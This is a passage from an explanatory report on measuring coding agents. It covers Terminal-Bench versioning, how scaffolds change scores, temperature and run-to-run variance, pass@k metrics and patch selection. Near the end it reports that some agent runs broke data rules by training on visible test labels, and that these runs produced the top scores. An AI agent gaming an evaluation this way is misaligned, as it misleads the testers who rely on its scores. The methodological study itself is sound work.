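Opus 4.6 scored 4.9 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Claude Code on version 2.0, but 6.3 points lower on version 2.1, so someone choosing a scaffold for that model would have reached opposite conclusions. The small changes in the table, including the drop for GPT-5.4 mini, could easily be chance, since the agents had to attempt the tasks again. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 12.1 points.

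Buchanan and colleagues found that the two versions ranked 19 combinations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). No system moved more than three places. Version 2.0 was therefore adequate for telling strong systems from weak ones, but unreliable for ranking systems with similar scores.

The average success rate on polyglot-c-py rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected its tests, and on caffe-cifar-10 it rose from 5% to 69.2%. Five such tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in the success rates of the revised tasks. Other revised tasks became harder to pass. The grading software for overfull-hbox had accepted some answers it should have rejected, because a broken environment left it with nothing to compare them to. After the fix, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

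Most of the revised tasks were hard ones, so strong agents had more to gain from the repairs. The two weakest systems in the comparison actually scored lower on version 2.1. This also makes it risky to convert old scores to new ones with a formula. The line that best fits the results of Buchanan and colleagues is:

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

The formula predicts 62.4% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which scored 70.1%, and 81.1% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, which scored 77.3%. It puts GPT-5.4 almost 19 points ahead, but the measured gap was about seven.

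A third version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, contains corrections that the Chinese developer Z.ai released before version 2.1 came out. According to Buchanan and colleagues, when an instruction and a test conflicted, Z.ai changed the instruction to match the test. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because a more detailed instruction can reveal part of the answer. Z.ai also adapted the tasks' environments to Claude Code, and reported that the environment changes alone raised Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified are therefore not comparable with scores on either official version.

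### What Terminal-Bench's version numbers mean

Version 2.1 looked like a minor update, but comparing systems on it required running them again. With version 4.0, in August 2026, the maintainers adopted semantic versioning, a convention from software development in which the position of the number that changes indicates the kind of change. Terminal-Bench defines the three positions as follows:

| Number that changes | Kind of change | What to do with old results |
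|---|---|---|
| First, as from 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Tasks, instructions, tools, or the agent's time and hardware | Run the agents again |
| Second, as from 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Tests or other grading rules | Grade the saved work again |
| Third, as from 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation and technical fixes that should not affect scores | Keep the results |

The division exists because running agents again is expensive, while grading saved work requires no new use of the model under test. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that each task has its own version number, and that the benchmark's number follows the largest change to any task. If only five tasks change enough to require new attempts, testers can rerun those five and keep the results for the others.

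Regrading is possible only if someone kept the agent's work. Since version 3.0, the evaluation harness has saved the files each agent produces and graded them in a separate container. Regrading those files is enough after a repair like the one to the Flipt task, where the old patch was already correct. A repair like the one to the Vuls task would require new attempts, because it changes the instruction the agents see.

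Under these rules, the changes in version 4.0 required a new first number. The maintainers removed eight of the 74 tasks: two that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also fixed 19 tasks and set the time limit to eight hours for every task.

The effect on scores was uneven. On version 3.0, Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 34.4%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists them at 44.5% and 37.3% on version 4.0. Removing tasks cannot explain all of Fable 5's rise. Its 33.8% corresponds to about 25 of 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight tasks that the maintainers removed, 25 successes on the remaining 66 would give only 37.9%. The rest of the rise must come from the longer time limits, the corrected tasks, different settings or chance,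 but the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

By November 2026, testers had moved to version 4.1. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses it, again with 66 tasks. Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on version 4.1. Under the new rules, this difference should come only from the grading, if testers regraded the same attempts. Artificial Analysis also marks another of its benchmarks, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, as having adjusted grading. The "AA" suffix means that the scores may not match those from the original benchmark.

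### When an old score can stand beside a new one

An old score can be compared with a new one if both agents had the same tasks, instructions, tools, limits and grading rules. If only the grading has changed, regrading the saved patches gives the old system a comparable score. If the instructions, tools or limits have changed for some of the tasks, the old system has to attempt those tasks again. If tasks have been added or removed, the total has to be recalculated, even when all the old results are still valid.

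Sometimes this is impossible because the old model is no longer available. A reader with task-by-task results can then compare the two systems on the tasks that did not change. For SWE-Bench Pro, 474 of the 642 remaining tasks had no individual changes to their instructions or tests, only changes to their grading files or to the software that all tasks share. Regrading old patches on those 474 tasks would give a much better comparison than using the two published totals. It would still favor an old system that had found fixes online. A score on this subset also should not be presented as a score on the whole benchmark.

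If neither the patches nor the task-by-task results are public, the old and new scores belong in separate tables. Even scores from the same version may not be comparable. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Terminus 2 scaffold scored 70.7% in the benchmark's comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.1, but 65.6% on its leaderboard. Since the version, model and scaffold are the same, the five-point difference must come from the settings, the hardware, the services that the testers used, or chance.

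## Separating the model from the scaffold

Even on a single version of a benchmark, the evidence on how much the scaffold matters looks contradictory. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that reviewers had rated hardest. They ran it in three scaffolds, and it solved 36 to 38 of the tasks in each.

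### How a scaffold can change the outcome

Scaffolds work in very different ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds, which give the model between 0 and 37 tools. Seven of them mainly use a simple loop like SWE-agent's. Agentless follows a fixed series of steps, and Moatless Tools searches a tree of possible patches. Most combine several methods, such as a loop with retries after a failed test. Retries give the model more chances to find a correct patch, so they can raise both the score and the cost without any change in the model.

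A model can also fail because it doesn't write its actions in the form the scaffold requires. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) ran four small open-weight models in five scaffolds on 413 GitHub issues. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 66 issues in Codex but only 2 in mini-SWE-agent, which accepted an action only as a shell command in the visible part of the reply. Some of the model's replies contained reasoning but no visible text, so the scaffold had nothing to run. The score of 2 out of 413 is a poor measure of how well this model can fix bugs.

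The rule for ending an attempt also matters. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent wait for the model to submit its work, but Codex and OpenCode (an open-source scaffold) stop as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. One of Zarzycki's issues was a feature request phrased as a question. In Codex, gpt-oss answered it with advice on using the program, which ended the attempt. SWE-agent's prompt tells the model to change the code.

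Scaffolds can also give a model wrong instructions. In Zarzycki's tests, Codex instructed models to edit files with a tool called `apply_patch` even when it didn't provide that tool. After the first call was rejected, gpt-oss called the missing tool again in 91.5% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for Qwen3-Coder, which often edited the files through the command line instead. Most gpt-oss attempts eventually produced an edit, but they took longer. Codex may work better as OpenAI ships it, because Zarzycki's setup hid the models' names from the scaffolds, which disabled any model-specific features.

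Long attempts can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history when it grows too long, while mini-SWE-agent keeps the full history and stops when it reaches the limit. Reaching the limit ended 11 of 45 attempts in one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B. This probably lowered the score only slightly, since the other two scaffolds failed most of the same tasks. The effect can be much larger when the limit is low. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold using a model limited to 20,480 tokens (word fragments), far fewer than most current models can take in. The version that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent stalled solved 72 of 169 tasks, against 43 for the version that kept the full history.

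Limits on single replies and commands can also cut off useful work. OpenCode does not ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. On the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in OpenCode ended this way, and all but one failed. In Claude Code, replies reached the maximum length in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there. Mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds, which is too short for many test suites. In Dan and colleagues' experiments, agents got around this by running long jobs in the background and waiting for them.

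### Large differences on leaderboards

Liu and colleagues used the public records of SWE-bench Verified to compare scores for the same model in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%, a range of 29.8 points. The range was 19.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 in eight scaffolds and 15.6 points for GPT-4o in six. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on the same benchmark changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

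The leaderboard ranges include more than the effect of scaffold design. Teams submitted results at different times and may have used different prompts or numbers of attempts. Liu and colleagues found five cases where a team submitted the same model and scaffold more than once. Scores within these cases differed by a median of 5.4 points, and by 23.2 points for EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A typical range between scaffolds, 15.6 points, is still almost three times that median.

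Faulty tasks explain part of the spread that Gorinova and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench. Correcting them in version 2.1 raised Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points. ForgeCode's score might also have risen, so the size of the remaining gap between the two is unknown.

### Small differences in controlled tests

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with the same time limit and no internet access. Pi and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, which mini-SWE-agent lacks.

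| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(The ranges come from unrounded scores.) GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored so close to 100% that no scaffold could have raised their scores much, though a bad one could have lowered them. On the 51 tasks in the Hard subset, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45. Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

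Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some of the runs unchanged, which gave them a comparison that most studies lack. At the median, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, as did changing the scaffold, while changing the model affected 26%. They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, where eight of the twelve pairwise differences between scaffolds were very likely smaller than 5 points. No scaffold was best overall.

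Some combinations of model and scaffold did show large effects. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lower score is likely due to replies being cut off at the length limit, although raising the limit on a sample of tasks did not improve the results by enough to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best of the three on the hard tasks. It solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the easier tasks, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were less than two points apart with this model. OpenCode's results with either model are therefore a misleading guide to its results with the other.

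Native scaffolds showed little advantage in February 2026, when the research organization METR compared Claude Code and Codex with two general scaffolds of its own. METR measured each agent's time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a person. When METR resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's other scaffold, Triframe, which rates several possible actions before each step, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR suggests that native scaffolds showed little advantage because companies design their products for work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. Time horizon is a different measure from resolve rate, so a native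 scaffold could still add a few points to a benchmark score.

Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 are similar. On 391 of the easier tasks, the model scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead of about two points may be real, but a single run of each system was not enough to confirm it.

The scaffold can affect token use more than the resolve rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in the scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, resolve rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, or at most four tasks. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task, though I would not rely on the exact ratio.

 

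Goose's total is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that normally resends its history each turn. Vats and Golev name differences in token accounting as one likely cause. Liu and Han priced each run's tokens at the vendor's list prices and found smaller differences between scaffolds. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code did not clearly solve more tasks.

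A simple scaffold doesn't always use fewer tokens. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

### When the choice of scaffold reverses a ranking

Zarzycki's results show how much a small model's score can depend on the scaffold. The table gives the number of issues solved out of 413.

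| Model | Codex | OpenCode | Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66 | 57 | 94 | 49 | 61 |

Zarzycki ran the Gemma model and DeepSeek's scaffold separately, under somewhat different conditions, so comparisons among the other three models and four scaffolds are more reliable. On the 411 issues with valid results for both models in both scaffolds, Nemotron solved 88 to Qwen's 62 in mini-SWE-agent, but Qwen solved 101 to Nemotron's 79 in SWE-agent. Across both scaffolds, they nearly tied, with 167 for Nemotron and 163 for Qwen. Both scaffolds are open-source and neither comes from the developer of either model, so a tester could have used only one, defended it as a neutral choice, and reported a clear winner.

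A model can also get similar totals in two scaffolds while solving different issues. Qwen solved 100 issues in DeepSeek's scaffold and 101 in SWE-agent, but only 63 issues were common to both. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, which Zarzycki cannot separate from the scaffold's effect with only one run in each scaffold.

The size of the scaffold's effect depends on more than the model's strength. In Liu and Han's tests, small Qwen models showed mostly modest differences between scaffolds. Large effects are more likely when a model cannot use a scaffold's tools properly or the scaffold ends its attempts early. Before accepting a low score, a tester should therefore check how many attempts contained no valid action or produced no patch. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete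 one.

### How much of the variation comes from the model

Bulut used the leaderboards to estimate how much of the variation between systems comes from their models and how much from their scaffolds. His method comes from educational testing. It treats each run as a student and each task as an exam question. For run *a*, which combines model *m* and scaffold *s*, the chance of resolving task *j* is given by:

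logit P(run *a* resolves task *j*) = μₘ + γₛ + δₐ − bⱼ

Here μ is the effect of the model, γ is the effect of the scaffold, and b is the difficulty of the task. The pair term, δ, covers whatever the separate effects of the model and scaffold do not explain. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50%. If μ, γ and δ add up to b, the system has a 50% chance of resolving the task. Adding one logit to that sum raises the chance to 73%.

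Bulut then estimated each effect's variance, a measure of how widely the effect differs between systems. The table shows each effect's share of the total variance, with 95% intervals where he calculated them.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 with one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
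| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |

The 38% in the first row is unreliable because, for most runs, the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's. Of the 111 models in the data, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appeared with only one model. If a company submits a new model in its own new scaffold, nobody else uses either one, and the run is 2 logits better than average, the data cannot show how much of the gain came from each. The method therefore divides the 2 logits roughly in proportion to the overall variances, assigning about 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. The scaffold gets its 0.76 even if it contributed nothing. When companies put their strongest models in scaffolds that nobody else uses, some of the models' strength can therefore appear as an effect of the scaffolds.

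To reduce this problem, Bulut kept only models run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds run with at least two models. This left 35 runs covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the scaffold's share fell to 14%. With so few systems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

Besides confounding, the scaffold's share fell because the smaller set happened to contain models of very unequal ability, which makes any other influence look minor. The variance of the model effect rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while that of the scaffold effect decreased only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would have been about 30%. For a reader choosing between two models of similar strength, the scaffold therefore matters more than a share of 14% suggests. With a variance of 0.85, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance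 of solving a task from 50% to about 72%.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence because more of its models were run with several scaffolds, and more of its scaffolds with several models. Its scaffold effects are also smaller, with a variance of 0.22. In both datasets, however, teams chose their own combinations, so these effects don't measure how a model's score would change if someone moved it to another scaffold.

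### Whether a good scaffold helps every model

If the effects of models and scaffolds simply added up, a better scaffold would help every model by the same number of logits, and the ranking of models would be the same in every scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, made this assumption and used an equation like Bulut's without the pair term. They tested it by predicting results for model-scaffold pairs that they had left out of the data, though each model and scaffold appeared in other runs.

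Ge and colleagues scored their predictions by AUC, the chance that a success receives a higher predicted probability than a failure. The predictions reached 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while predictions from each task's average difficulty alone reached 0.852 and 0.839. The gap is good evidence that knowing the model and scaffold helps, but weaker evidence that their effects add up, since the simpler method ignored both. They warn that the assumption of additive effects may fail as developers train more models for specialized scaffolds.

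Liu and colleagues tested whether the gap between two scaffolds changed with the model. In six of nine comparisons, the gap changed by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of tests. For example, EPAM's agent beat SWE-agent by 19.0 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by 10.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.

In some cases, the scaffold that scored higher with one model scored lower with another. According to Bulut's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with EPAM's agent. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent scored 26%, while Agentless and AutoCodeRover, two other open-source scaffolds, scored 38% to 39%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the gap between EPAM's agent and Agentless changed by 15.1 points from one model to the other. Agentless was about 13 points ahead with GPT-4o, so EPAM's agent must have been about 2 points ahead with Claude.

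That small lead depends on averaging EPAM's three submissions for Claude, which gives the 53%. With only the lowest submission, at 39.6%, Agentless would have been well ahead with both models, and there would be almost no sign of an interaction. Part of the reversal may therefore come from changes to EPAM's agent over time. Bulut notes that his pair term has the same problem, because it also includes differences between versions, numbers of attempts and repeated runs.

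Bulut's results fall between the two positions. Dropping the pair term made the equation fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so the model and scaffold effects are not exactly additive. But the pair term was small, and when two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. On Terminal-Bench, his predictions for runs he had left out were off by an average of 4.1 points when the model and scaffold both appeared in other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 7.4 points, no better than the 7.2-point error from using the average of the model's other runs.

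Adding the effects is thus a reasonable way to guess how an untested combination will perform, but it is too imprecise to rank systems with close scores, and it can fail badly for a model that does not work properly in a scaffold. Liu and colleagues also report that an additive equation explained 98.9% of the variation in 20 average scores. However, with 10 scaffolds and 7 models, the equation has 16 adjustable numbers, so it would fit 20 scores closely even if the effects did not add up.

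### Models trained inside one scaffold

Developers often train coding models on trajectories from a particular scaffold, and the models can learn its tools and format along with programming. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared open-weight models with versions that other teams had fine-tuned (trained further) for coding, using four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Both fine-tuned models in this table were trained with OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

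| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | Mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, fine-tuned | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model scored 29.3 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego fell to 8.4% in OpenCode, below the score of the model it was built from, because OpenCode could not parse the format of its tool calls. Most of its attempts contained no action the scaffold could carry out.

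Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused the differences between scaffolds, since the original models varied by fewer points. But the original models also had lower scores, so they had fewer points to lose. The original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego lost only 29%. The fine-tuned models also beat the original ones in every scaffold, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, so they had learned more than how to use OpenHands. Nex-N1 was trained on several formats but still scored 50.8% in Claude Code and only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

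A model whose scores improve in several scaffolds may still not have become better at programming in general. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested models that developers had fine-tuned on trajectories like those from SWE-bench. The tests used no scaffold and consisted of other kinds of tasks from Django's code, such as completing a function. The fine-tuned models did little or no better than the originals, so some of what they had learned was probably specific to fixing issues as an agent.

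### Choosing a reference scaffold, native scaffolds or both

Running every model in one reference scaffold shows how well each works with the same tools and instructions. This is the better choice for comparing models, because nobody can raise one model's score by giving it a special prompt. Bulut found that results in a reference scaffold also predict results in other scaffolds fairly well. Across 25 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models' ability in Terminus 2, a reference scaffold, had a correlation of 0.95 with their ability estimated from runs in other scaffolds.

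Mini-SWE-agent favors models that are good at using a plain command line and can badly underrate a model trained to use other tools. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) concludes that no set of tools is best for every model family and recommends adapting the scaffold to each one. Epoch AI warns that such customization makes models harder to compare and can lead testers to keep adjusting a scaffold until the benchmark score rises.

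Testing each model in its native scaffold measures what customers can get from each product. It favors developers that have spent the most effort on their scaffolds or trained their models to use them. It may put an open-weight model at a disadvantage if the model has no native scaffold and has to run in one built for another company's models. For instance, two fine-tuned models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested in Claude Code failed completely at first because its fixed context limit conflicted with theirs. The published scores were obtained after they fixed this.

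Tuning a scaffold can raise its score, but the gain may not carry over to tasks outside the benchmark. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by using 300 trajectories from tasks outside the benchmarks they tested. Their best system scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above the strongest baseline, GPT-6 Astra. A gain from tuning on the test tasks would be much weaker evidence that the scaffold had improved.

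Mixing the two kinds of scaffold in one table makes gaps between scores hard to interpret. The main results for SWE-Bench Pro V2 list Opus 5 in Claude Code at 99.4% and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.5%. This 1.9-point gap is barely larger than the 1.7-point difference between Kimi K3's scores in different scaffolds. The results are a fair comparison of the two combinations of model and scaffold, but they are not good evidence that Opus 5 is the stronger model.

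Where the budget allows, the best solution is to run each model in both a common reference scaffold and its native one. If the same model wins in both, the result does not depend on which of the two scaffolds is used. If the winner changes, the tester should report both results without naming one model as better overall. For an open-weight model without a native scaffold, the scaffold its developers used for training is the closest substitute.

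## Matching temperature, reasoning effort and the number of attempts

Two testers can run the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and still publish different scores. They may have used different sampling settings or levels of reasoning effort, or one may have counted the best of several attempts. Chance alone can also move a score by several points.

### What temperature does

A language model writes its text one token at a time. At each position it computes a number *z* for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model converts these numbers into probabilities:

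P(token *i*) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

*T* is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their numbers differ by 1, the model writes the more likely one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.3% of the time at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. The top-p and top-k settings limit the random draw to the most likely tokens.

In theory, an agent at temperature 0 does the same thing every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified. They tested each of three open-weight models in two scaffolds, both at its developer's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

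DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote the nano-agent scaffold themselves, so no developer could have trained a model in it. DeepSWE-preview was trained in the other scaffold, R2E-Gym. The table gives the average resolve rate over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

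| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 23.9% (1.4) |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% (1.2) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 34.4% (1.5) |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% (1.0) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 34.9% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% (1.6) | 35.4% (1.7) |

At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored 11.0 points lower in nano-agent and 15.2 points lower in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2's score changed by at most half a point, but its recommended temperature of 0.2 was already close to 0.

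Temperature can reverse a ranking. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, beat the original model by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but lost to it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. A tester who set every model to 0 for fairness would have concluded that the fine-tuning made the model worse.

### Why identical runs differ

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1.0, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4%. At temperature 0, the standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six cases, though with only ten runs each, some of the rises could be due to chance.

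Part of the cause is that computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware, how the software divides the work, and which other requests it processes at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is ranked higher. The commands an agent runs can also return slightly different output.

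One different token is enough to change an agent's later actions, because the model chooses each token based on everything it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the task django__django-9296, which asks for a method that lets programs loop over the pages of a `Paginator` object. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one attempt and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

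After the first wording, the model guessed a file's location and searched only that file. After the second, it searched the whole directory and read more of the code. Both attempts reached the right file. The second resolved the task, but the first put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax.

Attempts usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature therefore delays the divergence by a few dozen tokens in an attempt thousands of tokens long.

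### Measuring success over several attempts

If an agent has several attempts at each task, a tester can report more than one kind of score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task with *m* attempts, *c* of them successful, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

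pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

In the formula for pass@k, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over all tasks.

Suppose an agent resolves a task in 3 of 10 attempts:

- pass@1 = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30
- pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 21 ÷ 252 = 0.917
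- pass^2 = C(3, 2) ÷ C(10, 2) = 3 ÷ 45 = 0.067

The same ten attempts therefore give a score of 30%, 92% or 7%, depending on the metric. Pass@5 is useful for someone who can recognize a correct patch and is willing to try five times, while pass^k is more useful for someone who wants to leave the agent unattended.

The gaps are smaller across a whole benchmark, but still large. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 had a similar pass@1 of 34.9% in the same scaffold. A table that listed pass@5 for DeepSWE-preview and pass@1 for Devstral-2 would wrongly show DeepSWE-preview 18 points ahead.

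An agent's total score can also stay steady while the tasks it solves vary a lot from run to run. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and every run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent resolved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

### Averages, best runs and selected patches

A single complete run estimates pass@1, but the average of several is more precise and is the most useful estimate to publish. In either case, the report should give the number of runs, which many papers leave out.

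The best of several runs tends to overstate pass@1. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in R2E-Gym, but its best run reached 26.4%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 above it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, those gaps are 1.7 and 2.3 points. Reporting whichever effort level scored highest, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, can inflate a score in a similar way.

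Some systems write several patches for each task and submit one, chosen by a selector that has no access to the hidden tests. The selector might run tests that the agent wrote or use another model to compare the patches. Choosing at random would match pass@1 on average, and always choosing a correct patch when one exists would match pass@k. For DeepSWE-preview with five patches, a useful selector would therefore score between 34.4% and 52.9%.

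Such a score is legitimate, because a customer could use the selector too. But it is pass@1 for the whole system, including the extra attempts and the selector, not for the model in its ordinary scaffold. A table that includes both kinds of score should give the number of patches per task. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) tests selectors well by comparing them on the same stored set of attempts, so no selector can win by receiving luckier patches.

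In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured the gain from honest selection on a single task. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. It could test its work on one set of flights and was scored on a million others it never saw. The score was the AUC, here the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Keeping the best of three attempts, judged on the visible flights, raised the score on the hidden flights by 0.0081 at the median (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), about three quarters of the typical standard deviation between identical runs.

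Their results also show a danger in keeping the best attempt. In 10 of 312 runs, the agent's program broke the rules on data, for example by training on the labels of the visible test set. These runs included the seven highest scores. Without these 10 runs, the top score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs before choosing a winner. A tester who skipped that step would often have picked a run that broke the rules.

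In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of a retry that depends on the benchmark's hidden tests. An agent would try each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task at low effort and get a second attempt, at the highest effort they had tested, only if it failed those tests.

| Model | One attempt at the highest effort tested | Low effort, then a retry after failure |
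|---|---|---|
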